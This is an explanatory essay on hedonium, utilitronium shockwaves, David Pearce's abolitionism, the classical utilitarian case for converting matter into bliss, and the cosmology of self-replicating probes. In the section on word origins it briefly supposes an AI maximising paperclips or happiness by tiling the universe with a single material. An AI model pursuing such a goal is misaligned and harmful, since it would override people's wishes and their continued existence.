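# Hedonium, the utilitronium shockwave and the abolitionist alternative

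## What hedonium, utilitronium and abolitionism mean

Hedonium is a hypothetical form of matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy. Nobody knows how to make it. Philosophers and futurists discuss it because classical utilitarianism, one of the simplest theories of right and wrong, seems to imply that a civilisation with good enough technology should turn everything it can reach into hedonium, including its own citizens. The result would be a uniform universe with as much pleasure as possible.

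Abolitionists want instead to use the same technology to redesign the biology of human and animal minds until all involuntary suffering is gone. These minds would continue to exist, as different from one another as they are now and still thinking and curious, but their feelings would range from good to far better than anyone feels today. The British philosopher David Pearce is the best-known abolitionist.

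One proposal for the far future is uniform bliss, and the other is a civilisation of varied minds that never suffer. Suffering-focused thinkers give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. They mostly want nobody in either future to be in pain, and many of them care little how much bliss there is beyond that.

### The ethics behind the words

In ethics, hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. "Pleasure" covers any experience that feels good, such as a warm bath or the satisfaction of finishing a proof. A hedonist can value friendship and knowledge, but only because they eventually make someone feel better.

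Adding pleasures and pains together requires a scale with a zero. Hedonic zero is the neutral point between feeling bad and feeling good. Here, w stands for how far above or below that point one being feels during one moment. Someone whose w falls from +8 to +3 has lost something and will probably notice, but on this scale she is not suffering. Pearce's programme depends heavily on the possibility of feeling worse without suffering.

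Classical utilitarianism is the view that one should maximise total pleasure minus total pain. In the notation above, one adds up w for every being and every moment, and picks the action that makes the sum largest. The sum doesn't depend on whose pleasure it is, or on whether the being who feels it existed before the action.

That last feature is the total view, which holds that a population is as good as the sum of wellbeing in it. If ten people each feel +5 at some moment, the sum is 50. Adding an eleventh at +1 raises the sum to 51, so on the total view the world is better, even though the average has dropped and none of the first ten has gained anything. Replacing all eleven with one being at +100 would be better still. Someone with a person-affecting view would deny that adding the eleventh person is an improvement. On that view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or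 worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, and the eleventh person exists only if added.

Negative utilitarianism is the view that one should minimise suffering. It keeps the negative values of w and counts every positive one as zero. The ten people, the eleven and the lone ecstatic being all score zero, because none of them suffers. A world with a billion people at +100 and one person at −1 scores worse. In the lexical form of the view, happiness counts only to break ties between outcomes with equal suffering.

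This is a minority position in academic philosophy. In its critique of *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, the Center for Reducing Suffering lists academics who have endorsed such views or something close to them. Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist place themselves in the negative utilitarian "family", J. W. N. Watkins called himself "sort of negative utilitarian", and Clark Wolf defends a version for decisions about population.

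The exact position of hedonic zero matters more to negative utilitarians than to classical utilitarians. If the population is fixed, a classical utilitarian can move the zero without changing how she ranks outcomes, because every total shifts by the same amount. She needs its true position only when beings come into or go out of existence. A negative utilitarian always needs it, because she counts only experiences below it.

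### Four kinds of matter

Computronium is matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and the definitions of the other materials build on it. The encyclopaedia article *Computronium* credits the idea to Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who in 1991 imagined a "programmable matter" that could model virtually any real object. The word now also refers to the best possible computer that a given amount of matter could make.

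The researcher Carl Shulman used this idea to define hedonium in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), a post on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium. He suggests that very efficient hardware could run copies of animal nervous systems on much less energy than living bodies use. One could then strip the software down to just the features that produce the most pleasure from a given amount of hardware. Computronium running that software is hedonium, while computronium running software tuned for the most pain per unit of energy is dolorium. Shulman expresses their efficiency in "hedons per joule" and "dolors per joule", and his default guess is that the two figures are equal.

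Shulman's version assumes that a computer can feel something. Pearce denies that ordinary digital computers can. In the Facebook postings collected as *Social Media Pre-2014* (2013), he argues that they cannot solve the binding problem, the puzzle of how separate bits of processing combine into one unified experience. If he is right, the most blissful matter is not computronium, and a galaxy of Shulman's hardware would feel nothing. The definition at the start of this section fits both views because it refers to matter and pleasure but not to computing.

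Utilitronium, the broader term, means matter arranged to produce the most of whatever a utilitarian counts as valuable. If only pleasure counts, utilitronium and hedonium are the same thing, and many writers treat the words as synonyms. But the EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry points out that a preference utilitarian, who thinks that what matters is satisfying preferences, would want a different material.

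A very simple mind might have one intense desire, that a certain lamp stay lit. If the lamp stays lit, the preference is satisfied, even if the mind feels no contentment or cannot see the lamp. A preference utilitarian who puts no further conditions on which preferences count could therefore fill a galaxy with such minds and their lamps and call it utilitronium. A hedonist would consider the galaxy wasted if the minds felt no pleasure. Conversely, hedonium that felt bliss but had no preferences, if that is possible, would be worthless to this preference utilitarian.

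"Utilitronium" also has a looser meaning that doesn't depend on utilitarianism. In decision theory, "utility" is a number for how strongly an agent favours an outcome, whatever its reasons, and the Alignment Forum's *Utilitronium* entry uses that sense. Its example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make more paperclips, so for that AI utilitronium is paperclips.

The same entry adds that for an agent with more complex values, no uniform arrangement of matter would be best. Under Shulman's definition, the uniformity of utilitronium or hedonium is a guess about what the most efficient design would be, not part of what either word means. Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, writes only that people "generally" assume utilitronium to be fairly homogeneous. If intricate minds turned out to be the most efficient way to produce intense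 pleasure, hedonium would consist of intricate minds, and it would differ much less from Pearce's own proposal. Nearly everyone in this debate, however, expects the most efficient bliss to be simple and repetitive.

A utilitronium shockwave is the spread of this material through space by von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from whatever matter they find. Pearce describes the probes moving outwards at or near the speed of light, first across our galaxy, then across the local cluster of galaxies and the supercluster beyond it. It is called a shockwave because, from outside, it would look like an expanding sphere.

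### Where the words come from

The history is short and rather murky because most of it took place in wiki edits and comment threads, mainly on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in rationality and AI.

On 7 June 2010 the LessWrong user PeerInfinity created a wiki page for "utilitronium". In his opening note, preserved in the edit history at LessWrong (2010), he warned that the term was not on Wikipedia and "isn't easily googlable" but said that some comments on the site mentioned the concept. The idea was therefore already in circulation, though it is not known who coined the word or when. PeerInfinity soon added that for a classical utilitarian the most likely form of utilitronium would be computronium that simulates minds at the highest pleasure a mind can have. This is close to what Shulman would call hedonium two years later. The sentence was removed that summer, and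 in July Vladimir Nesov rewrote the page, moving it towards the paperclip sense.

The first version of the wiki page also linked to an entry on "utilitronium shockwave". The phrase is prominent in Pearce's work and he may have invented it, but the page is older than any of his uses that have a firm date. His postings about it in *Social Media Pre-2014* date from 2012 and 2013. His fullest explanation appeared on the blog Qualia Computing in 2019, as an excerpt from an earlier, undated piece.

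The term "orgasmium" dates from the same period. Its LessWrong wiki entry, also created by PeerInfinity, describes it as "a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness" in a constant state of supreme bliss, and suggests that an AI programmed to maximise happiness might tile the universe with it. The entry adds that some readers think this would be good, while others take its unattractiveness as evidence that happiness is not all we value. The page once redirected to utilitronium. Someone objected on the discussion page that utilitronium is whatever its creator most wants and "need not be sentient", whereas orgasmium has to feel something. Replying in January 2011, Nesov agreed that utility is not necessarily something anyone experiences. The distinction between the two materials dates at least from that exchange.

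Shulman's post followed on 24 March 2012 and supplied the terms now in use, "hedonium" and "dolorium", "as in 'hedonistic' and 'dolorous'". He wanted them for estimating the total pleasure and pain in the galaxy. If a future civilisation devotes any real share of its resources to either material, ordinary humans and animals contribute very little to that total, so a hedonistic utilitarian can estimate it from the expected amounts of hedonium and dolorium alone. "Hedonium" is also less awkward to use in academic discussion than "orgasmium", and it doesn't suggest that the pleasure must be sexual.

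Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, used the word "hedonium" in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the dangers of advanced AI published by an academic press. The EA Forum takes its definition of hedonium from page 140 of that book. LessWrong's editors eventually changed the title of their entry from "orgasmium" to "hedonium".

Writers never quite settled on how to use these terms. In the LessWrong posts he gathered on his website as *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), Pearce uses "hedonium", "orgasmium" and "utilitronium" in much the same sense, and "dolorium" for their dreaded opposite. When he says that classical utilitarians must produce "utilitronium", he nearly always has pleasure in mind, so "hedonium" would be more exact.

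### Abolitionism

Pearce published *The Hedonistic Imperative* online in 1995. Its title plays on Kant's categorical imperative, as Ludwig Raal remarks in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, an interview with Pearce. The manifesto aims to abolish suffering in all sentient life through biotechnology and any other useful technology. According to the EA Forum's *David Pearce* entry, he holds that this is both technically feasible and ethically rational. Evolution gave animals a motivational system that runs partly on misery. Pearce would replace it with one that runs on "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss", a range of pleasant states, all above hedonic zero, whose differences guide behaviour as pain and pleasure do now. A bad decision would feel less wonderful than a good one. In practice this means raising the hedonic set-point, the level of mood to which a person tends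 to return after good or bad news. People could keep most of their present values and concerns. In 1998 Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, who later wrote about hedonium in a well-known book.

Both programmes aim to end suffering and create bliss on a scale that no human being has felt, and both would do so by redesigning matter instead of by political reform or moral education. Their supporters could work together for a long time. Pearce thinks that for the foreseeable future even a strict classical utilitarian must work for intelligent bliss, since nobody can make the undifferentiated kind. But the two sides disagree about what to do with minds and matter once suffering is gone, and the eventual conflict is hard to avoid because the same atoms cannot form both a happy, thinking person and hedonium.

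Pearce made this point on his website, HedWeb, in a reply to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who had written that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world. Pearce answered that the classical utilitarian is the one obliged to convert Ord's matter and energy into utilitronium, "erasing you, your memories and indeed human civilisation". He argued that a negative utilitarian has no such obligation, because once suffering is gone "all our ethical duties will have been discharged", and a rich posthuman civilisation can remain.

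The reply works well for a negative utilitarian who gives happiness no weight. It works less well for a lexical one, who uses happiness to break ties between outcomes with equal suffering. William Joy describes Pearce as the lexical kind in an interview, *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (2025). A civilisation on gradients of bliss and a universe of hedonium both contain no suffering, so the lexical view favours hedonium, which by definition has the most happiness. To defend his civilisation, Pearce has to say that the extra happiness would make the world better but that no one has a duty to bring it about. His line about duties being discharged suggests that he thinks this.

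## The classical utilitarian case for converting matter into bliss

Pearce tells Ord that a classical utilitarian must turn the world into utilitronium, but he leaves out most of the steps. The full argument has five premises.

1. Pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and pain the only thing bad in itself.
2. The value of pleasure and pain adds up across beings.
3. A pleasure counts equally wherever and whenever someone feels it, and whatever that someone is made of.
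4. One ought to bring about the largest possible total of pleasure minus pain.
5. Engineered matter can feel pleasure, and can produce far more of it per unit of energy than human lives do.

Therefore, whoever can convert the available matter into hedonium ought to do so.

Premises 1 to 4 together make up classical utilitarianism. Premise 5 is a claim about minds and physics, which no moral theory can settle.

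The argument implies that all resources should go to hedonium, rather than just a large share, because its premises include no diminishing returns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a civilisation has 100 units of energy to use each year. Each unit yields 2 units of pleasure if it goes to human lives and 1,000 if it goes to hedonium. An all-human civilisation produces 200 units of pleasure a year, an even split produces 50,100, and hedonium alone produces 100,000. Each unit of energy moved from people to hedonium adds 998 units of pleasure, and the hundredth adds as much as the first. The argument would therefore justify keeping only the people needed to maintain the hedonium.

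The argument depends little on the words "far more" in premise 5. If hedonium yielded 3 units of pleasure instead of 1,000, the civilisation should still convert everything, provided the hedonium lasted long enough for its extra pleasure to outweigh the losses from conversion. Those losses include killing people, which a classical utilitarian counts only as lost pleasure and added distress.

### Doctrines that reject a premise

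Preference utilitarians deny that pleasure is the only good. So do objective-list theorists, who think that things like knowledge and friendship are good for a person whether or not she enjoys them. Both can appeal to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies any experience one likes. Many people say they would refuse to enter it.

The summing of pleasure in premise 2 has a wider range of opponents. Negative utilitarians reject it, as do people with person-affecting views, who don't think creating new blissful beings makes things better. Average utilitarians, who want the highest average pleasure per being, also reject the sum, but their view gives humanity little protection because a universe of ecstatic beings has a very high average. It does not give them a reason to keep adding such beings, since one blissful mind alone would have as high an average as a galaxy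 of them.

Egoists reject premise 3 because they think each person has reason to promote only her own pleasure. Ordinary morality also conflicts with it by allowing parents to put their own children first. Economists who discount the future give a benefit less weight the later it arrives.

Deontologists reject premise 4 because they hold that some acts, such as killing an unwilling person, are wrong even when they lead to the best result. Pearce's milder response, that nobody has a duty to create the extra happiness, also means rejecting premise 4.

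### Knowing that pleasure is good by feeling it

Few philosophers find hedonism intuitive, as Neil Sinhababu admits in *The epistemic argument for hedonism* (2024). He defends it by appealing to direct acquaintance rather than moral intuition, arguing that we know pleasure is good by experiencing it, just as we know what yellow looks like by seeing it. This is probably the best support for premise 1, because it offers a reason to trust our belief in pleasure's goodness more than our other moral beliefs.

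In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, Sharon Hewitt Rawlette (2023) imagines a scientist listing every quality in human experience. After colours, sounds, smells and the like, two qualities remain that the scientist can describe only as "good" and "bad". Rawlette takes these words to describe accurately how the experiences feel, and she thinks we get our idea of intrinsic value from such feelings. A creature that never felt anything good or bad might still seek some things and avoid others, but it would have no idea what could justify the seeking. She concludes that to be intrinsically good is, by definition, to have the felt quality of goodness.

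Rawlette's view conflicts with two famous arguments. David Hume held that no "ought" follows from an "is", and Rawlette replies that the felt quality is both. G. E. Moore pointed out that for any descriptive property we can still sensibly ask whether it is good. Allan Gibbard similarly observes that "Not all that is pleasant is good" makes sense, while "Not all that is pleasant is pleasant" does not. Rawlette answers that "good" has several senses, and that a pleasure can be good in itself and still do harm. She applies this even to a torturer. If his pleasure feels as good as that of someone nursing an injured bird, it has the same intrinsic value, but a disposition to enjoy torture is terrible because of its effects on everyone else.

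Another objection is that pain is bad only because we mind it. Christine Korsgaard observes that pain is less horrible for someone who can stop fighting it. In reply, Rawlette divides pain into a bodily sensation and a feeling of badness. Morphine and some kinds of brain surgery can remove the badness and leave the sensation. She argues that the badness is not merely an urge to avoid something, because the body can pull away by reflex without conscious pain, and newborn babies seem to feel pain although they cannot plan an escape.

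She also cites Paul Brand, who made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who couldn't feel damage to their hands and feet. The patients ignored the sensors' painless warnings. Brand's team then tried a system that caused pain where the patients could still feel it, but they preferred to switch it off.

Brand's experience is good evidence that felt badness motivates people in a way that neutral signals do not, but weaker evidence that it justifies anything. The philosopher Sharon Street, whom Rawlette argues against, could accept every detail of the leprosy case and still hold that the badness of pain depends on our attitudes towards it.

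Premise 1 also includes the claim that nothing except pleasure is good. Rawlette derives this from her definition of intrinsic goodness, which someone who believes in the value of knowledge has no reason to accept. Sinhababu argues for it separately, starting from moral scepticism. People disagree so widely about fundamental moral questions that a large share of moral beliefs must be false. At the end of the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and Homer treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. Cultures have differed just as sharply over slavery. Sinhababu argues that when error is this common, we should keep only beliefs formed by a reliable process, and that whatever produces most moral beliefs is evidently unreliable.

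In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu makes an exception for introspection. He argues that a person enjoying something can tell that her experience is good, just as a person looking at a lemon can tell that her experience of yellow is bright. Since introspection is reliable about features of experience such as the volume of a sound, he thinks we should also trust it about goodness. He compares this to Galileo's use of the telescope. It had proved reliable for distant objects on Earth, which was a reason to trust what it showed of Jupiter's moons.

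The argument from disagreement gives us grounds to doubt other values, and Sinhababu says he doubts them without rejecting them. He concludes that pleasure is "probably" the only good thing, which is an awkward basis for an irreversible project. A hedonist who is 90 per cent sure still sees a one in ten chance that conversion would permanently destroy something else of value, and classical utilitarianism has no rule for weighing that chance. Sinhababu also notes that getting from hedonism to utilitarianism requires further principles about summing value and acting on it, and he allows that there could coherently be duties that override good consequences.

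Joe Carlsmith (2022), a philosopher who is not a hedonist, thinks the appeal to acquaintance fails altogether. He grants for the sake of argument that we are directly acquainted with our experiences and that pleasure has a distinctive feel. He then considers two kinds of moral realist. Some think goodness is something beyond the natural world, by which Carlsmith means everything purely descriptive, including conscious experience. They would learn about pleasure by being acquainted with it, but not about any further property of goodness. If that property belonged to eating bricks instead, we would have the same attitudes we have now. Other realists identify goodness with some natural property. They still have to work out which one, by analysing the concept of goodness and then finding what fits it, and they can't do either just by feeling pleasure.

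Rawlette could answer that her definition already settles the conceptual question. The dispute is then about whether her scientist, in writing "good", is reporting a feature of the experience or judging it. More introspection is unlikely to settle this, since both sides can agree about what the pleasure feels like. Carlsmith seems right that the argument doesn't exempt hedonists from the usual doubts about moral knowledge. Even so, he says he likes pleasure a lot, and he calls "casual scorn" towards optimal pleasure foolish. A utilitarian can still believe premise 1 on other grounds, but without the argument from acquaintance she has to rely on intuition, and most people's intuitions favour other goods as well.

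### Adding up pleasure across beings and centuries

If a pleasure is good because of how it feels, it is hard to see why it should matter who feels it or when. Sinhababu thinks that anyone having exactly the experience he is enjoying now would be having a good experience, just as anyone with his experience of lemon yellow would be having a bright one. He can't introspect other people's pleasures or his own pleasures of next year, but he has the same reason to expect both to be good. He extends the point to nonhuman animals and other beings unlike us, provided they can feel pleasure. On this view, a pleasure's value doesn't depend on what the being who feels it is made of, as premise 3 requires.

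Rawlette offers three reasons why another person's pleasure should count equally for me. First, she says that pain feels like something that anyone able to help ought to relieve. Second, the feeling contains no reference to who should act. Third, she doubts that personal identity is deep enough to matter. Continuities of memory, desire and belief link my present self to my future self, but she sees nothing in these links that gives me more reason to promote my own future pleasure than a stranger's. Many people think these links do matter, and they can reject her third reason.

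Even if every pleasure counts, adding them up requires a common unit. Rawlette reports research by Michel Cabanac and others in which people rated physical and mental pleasures on a single scale, then tended to make the choices that gave the highest sum. This suggests that one person can weigh her own pleasures against each other. It does not show how to compare pleasures between two people, let alone between a person and a block of hedonium. Sinhababu's reasoning covers beings with identical experiences, but hedonium is of interest because its experiences would be far more intense than ours.

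The case for ignoring when a pleasure or pain occurs is simpler. A toothache in the year 3000 will hurt as much as one today, and on premise 1 only the hurting makes it bad in itself. Pearce therefore holds that, uncertainty about outcomes aside, a utilitarian cannot accept any discount rate distinguishable from zero. A utilitarian may give less weight to a future pleasure because it might never happen, but not because it is far off.

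The argument depends on not discounting future pleasure at all. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a pleasure 1,000 years from now counts for about one 21,000th of the same pleasure today. For a pleasure 10,000 years away, the 21,000 becomes a 44-digit number. At 0.1 per cent, the same reduction takes about ten times as long. The shockwave's growth cannot make up for this, because the volume inside a sphere expanding at the speed of light grows with the cube of time, and any constant positive discount rate eventually shrinks value faster than that. With no discounting, Pearce says, the shockwave is worth working for even if it is centuries or millennia away.

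Refusing to discount means only that future people's pleasures matter as much as ours if those people exist. One can believe this and still deny that we have any reason to create them, so the case for hedonium also depends on the total view, which premise 2 introduces.

### Whether engineered matter can feel

The case for converting matter into hedonium depends on whether hedonium would feel anything. Pearce thinks that digital computers cannot solve the binding problem. In a conversation with Joy, he imagines replacing each 1 and 0 in a computer with a speck of experience, then running the program as before. He says the result would be a heap of specks, not a mind, however complex the code. He suspects that minds capable of pleasure and pain depend on the properties of carbon and liquid water, but he accepts that he might be wrong and proposes to test his theory with an experiment on quantum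 interference in the nervous system.

Even if Pearce is right about computers, premise 5 might still hold in another form, since engineered living tissue is also matter. The classical utilitarian would then have to show that such tissue could feel more pleasure per unit of energy than people do.

Jack Thompson, who writes about philosophy of mind, is more hopeful. *Illusionists should try to build hedonium*, his forum post apparently from 2026, makes a practical proposal based on illusionism. As he presents it, illusionism accepts that experiences are real but denies that they have the private, indescribable and non-physical properties that introspection seems to reveal. On this view, pain is a physical process in the brain, not something extra that the process generates. Anyone who built the right process for pleasure would therefore have built pleasure, and finding that process is a hard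 but ordinary scientific problem.

Thompson gives illusionism a probability of about 60 per cent. His project has four steps: gather the existing evidence on pleasant and unpleasant experience, identify signs that a system is having such experience, design simple mechanisms for pleasure and pain, and build the pleasant ones if that takes few resources. He wants to begin before people make lasting decisions about the design of AI systems, some of which might be able to suffer. He says that happiness is good, other things being equal, and that we should make plenty of it if we can do so without giving up much else we value, but he does not want to fill the universe with hedonium.

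One reader objected that the smallest system to qualify as feeling pleasure might do so only trivially, as a thermostat trivially pursues a goal. This is a serious problem for hedonium in particular, because efficiency favors the simplest mind that still feels pleasure, and we would be least sure that the simplest designs feel it.

Illusionism also fits badly with the argument from acquaintance. Sinhababu's argument depends on introspection being trustworthy about what experience is like, but illusionists think introspection systematically misleads us about the nature of experience. Someone who uses illusionism to show that hedonium is possible would therefore find it harder to argue from how pleasure feels that hedonium is the only thing worth making. Thompson sees part of this difficulty. He says illusionists still have to explain which physical features of pleasure make it good, and he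 doubts whether they can.

### Who accepts the conclusion, and what they could do about it

Pearce calls converting the world into bliss a "disguised implication" of classical utilitarianism, but he doesn't accept it and, as in his reply to Ord, uses it as an argument against the theory. He still presents the case for hedonium with some sympathy. He observes that people rarely complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long, and asks whether anyone would want a far more intense bliss to stop. But he thinks the prospect can motivate only "a rare kind of hyper-systematiser".

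One person whom it does motivate has proposed the shockwave as a cause on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. The contributor considers it the best possible outcome for intelligent life and says the post is not a *reductio ad absurdum* of utilitarianism. The contributor argues that the potential pleasure is so vast that even a tiny increase in the odds of a shockwave outweighs almost any other good work. Yet the contributor would spare solar systems that contain life, partly as a hedge in case something besides pleasure matters. A strict reading of the five premises allows no such exemption.

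A classical utilitarian who accepted this whole argument could do little about it today, because nobody can make hedonium. One commenter on the forum recommended working on what a shockwave would require, such as human survival and better spaceflight. The commenter also mentioned the "long reflection", which the philosopher William MacAskill has suggested. This is a period of perhaps many centuries in which a safe civilisation debates what is worth doing before it does anything irreversible.

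This advice is sensible, but the arithmetic behind it is less one-sided than it looks. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving long enough and, if it does, a 1 per cent chance of choosing hedonium, which makes the chance of a shockwave 0.8 per cent. Adding one percentage point to the chance of survival raises this to 0.81 per cent, while adding one point to the chance of choosing hedonium doubles it to 1.6 per cent. On these invented figures, persuasion would be far more effective if the two improvements were equally hard to achieve. But persuasion is surely harder, because people know some ways to make extinction less likely, whereas nobody knows how to shift a decision that lies centuries or millennia in the future.

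Utilitarians also have a general reason not to convert things that belong to other people. Rawlette argues that people usually produce the best results by following rules, such as keeping promises and respecting rights, rather than calculating each case afresh, because we predict consequences badly, need to be able to rely on one another, and are biased towards ourselves and those we love. She would allow an exception when, for example, taking one innocent life is almost certain to save 10,000 others.

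Hedonium would easily meet a condition about the size of the benefit. But a would-be converter could not be close to certain of success, because there is no working design and no accepted test of whether a system feels bliss. If scientists later supplied both, Rawlette's reasons for following rules would count much less against conversion, and a strict classical utilitarian would have to reexamine the five premises.

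## How much bliss the reachable universe could hold

The pleasure to be gained from conversion depends on how much energy a civilisation can reach and how much pleasure it can get from each unit. Physics gives a rough estimate of the energy, but there is no comparable estimate of the pleasure per unit because nobody knows how hedonium would work.

### Launching the probes

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) drew up a detailed plan for reaching other galaxies with self-copying probes. They wanted to understand why no aliens have arrived here, so they asked how hard the journey would be for humanity.

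Their plan begins on Mercury. Machines there start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power to dig up rock, turn it into thin mirrors and launch them into orbit around the Sun. The mirrors send back power, which speeds up the digging. If each batch takes five years to make and place, and a third of the sunlight ends up as useful power, the machines use up the planet in about 31 years, most of it in the last four. The result is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors that captures most of the Sun's light.

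The swarm powers electromagnetic guns that fire probes directly at every galaxy within range. Each probe carries a replicator, the part that copies itself, and usually a rocket for braking. On arrival the replicator lands on a planet or asteroid, builds a new swarm and fires probes at other stars in that galaxy. Two or three generations can reach nearly every star. At 99 per cent of the speed of light a speck of dust can destroy a probe, so Armstrong and Sandberg allow 40 probes per galaxy.

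The six hours in their title are the time the swarm needs to power all the launches in their most demanding case, with fusion rockets for braking and a launch speed of 80 per cent of light speed. This assumes a replicator of only 30 grams, including its AI, a weight based largely on an analogy with nature, where an acorn of about a gram can grow into an oak. The replicator in a 1980 engineering design would weigh 500 tonnes, and launching replicators that heavy would take 11,400 years, which is still very short by astronomical standards.

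*Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), an essay by a self-described non-physicist, is more pessimistic about the journey. A probe's electronics must keep working for billions of years, so the essay proposes giving each probe spare-part factories and 10 to 50 tonnes of shielding per tonne of payload. Even then, it predicts that most probes will fail and suggests sending 100 or 1,000 to each galaxy. Trillions of launches would still need only about 0.1 per cent of the Sun's output over a few thousand years, so energy does not seem to be the obstacle. Reliability might be, because no one can test a machine for a billion years.

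In a utilitronium shockwave, the replicators must also take apart the planets around each star, build the most blissful material they can, and run it on the star's light.

### How far the probes can go

The expansion of space is accelerating, so a probe sent to a distant galaxy is chasing a target that recedes ever faster. Let a(t) be the scale of the universe at time t, with a = 1 today. If t is in years, light that leaves now covers ∫ dt/a(t) light-years, measured at the universe's present scale. If a(t) grows as e^(Ht), that distance never exceeds 1/H light-years.

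The event horizon is the maximum distance that anything we send today could ever reach. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts it at a redshift of about 1.8, which corresponds to roughly 16 billion light-years in the standard model. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a photograph of very distant galaxies, are already beyond it, and we see them only by light that left them long ago.

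Probes can't reach as far as light, because the expansion of the universe also reduces their speed relative to the galaxies they pass. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how far probes could reach at three launch speeds.

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Greatest distance, on today's map | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 billion light-years | 116 million |
| 80% | 7.6 billion light-years | 762 million |
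| 99% | 13.3 billion light-years | 4.13 billion |

A probe travelling at half the speed of light can reach fewer than 3 per cent of the galaxies available to one at 99 per cent. *Preliminary Notes* uses a simpler rule, in which the accessible volume grows with the cube of the speed. That rule gives about 13 per cent instead. It overstates how far slow probes can reach because it leaves out the speed they lose on the way.

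Starting late would put far fewer galaxies out of reach than travelling slowly. *Preliminary Notes* estimates that about one galaxy a year slips out of range, so a long reflection of 1,000 years would lose around 1,000 galaxies out of some four billion, or one in four million. Leaving a whole galaxy unconverted would give up only about one in four billion.

According to Centauri Dreams' *Autumn Among the Galaxy Clusters* (2024), the physicist Dan Hooper calculates that every star outside our Local Group will pass beyond our horizon within about 100 billion years. He imagines an advanced civilisation moving stars closer to home before then. A civilisation that only wanted hedonium would have less reason to do this, since classical utilitarianism counts bliss equally even in a galaxy that nobody can visit.

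All these limits assume that the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Cosmologists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, whose density the standard model treats as constant. Data from DESI, a survey that maps millions of galaxies, fit that model on their own, but combined with other measurements they suggest that dark energy is changing. EPFL, a Swiss university that has joined the survey, puts the evidence at 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, below the 5 sigma that physicists require for a discovery. Turyshev (2026), in *Dark Energy After DESI DR2*, works out how small errors in supernova measurements could bias this result, and how accurate the measurements must be to support it. Dark-energy results from the full survey are expected in 2027, according to Techno-Science's *5 years of observations for an incredibly detailed 3D map*.

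The limit on reach is a prediction of the standard model, and astronomers are now testing one of that model's central assumptions, that dark energy is constant. A change in dark energy over time would not by itself remove the event horizon, but *Relaxation Dark Energy* (2026) describes a model in which the acceleration eventually stops, the integral above grows without limit and there is no event horizon. In that model, a single coasting probe would still lose its speed and stall, but probes that relaunched from galaxy to galaxy could continue indefinitely.

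### Whether pleasure slows a probe down

Each galaxy within the horizon presumably goes to whoever reaches it first. If probes designed to create happiness are slower than probes designed only to spread, very little of the universe will end up being used to create happiness. Shulman examined this worry on Reflective Disequilibrium by imagining two neighbouring civilisations that set out at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible.

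Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts. They can behave like Locusts until they reach the farthest accessible galaxies, and only then start making people happy. Their one handicap is that each probe must carry an instruction to switch. A probe already needs software, star maps and technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes in all, and Shulman guesses that the instruction would add about one part in a billion. Data is also a small part of a probe's mass, so he estimates the loss of speed at about one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind. At nearly the speed of light, that is a delay of under four days, and a single meteorite impact could matter more.

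Armstrong and Sandberg's figures make the guess look reasonable. The densest storage they consider, a diamond whose two kinds of carbon atom serve as bits, would hold 100 exabytes in about 16 milligrams. A billionth of that would weigh about half a trillionth as much as their 30-gram replicator.

The argument depends on the universe being finite in practice. Shulman points out that a speed penalty of one part in a trillion is negligible over 10 billion light-years but overwhelming over a trillion trillion, because the faster probes would by then have surrounded the slower ones. Accelerating cosmic expansion prevents this by limiting how far probes can travel. If the acceleration stops and the horizon disappears, as *Relaxation Dark Energy* allows, the Locusts' tiny advantage could eventually decide the outcome.

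The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on the post, agreed that late switching could work but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it is easier to program patience into a probe than to find a patient human. He also expects error-correcting codes to keep the instruction from mutating as living things do.

Another commenter suggested that the probes themselves might suffer, with each one that ran out of energy experiencing something like starvation. Shulman thought this would hardly change the total, because a probe is mostly fuel, engine and shielding, with little room for computation, while the happy systems would get far more resources. This is probably right if suffering is simply subtracted from happiness, but it is less reassuring to anyone who gives priority to preventing suffering.

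Pearce asked in the same thread who would win if the Eudaimonians raced classical utilitarians instead of Locusts. He suspected that a utilitronium shockwave would be technically easier than creating complicated happy lives, and the instructions for hedonium might well be shorter. But if Shulman is right about the mass, shorter instructions would make no practical difference to the probes' speed. Other things being equal, the side that launches first should get more galaxies.

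### From stars to lives

In 2003 Bostrom estimated how many possible lives humanity loses by delaying its expansion into space. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, which contains about 10^13 stars. He supposed that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations per second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10^17. Each star could then run 10^25 people at once, and the supercluster 10^38. If each person lives for a century, 10^38 lives are lost for every century of delay, which Bostrom gives as about 10^29 per second. If people instead have biological bodies and each star supports 10^10 of them, the loss is still more than 10^13 lives per second.

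Bostrom concluded that preventing extinction matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what they offer, whereas extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that, for a utilitarian, lowering the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

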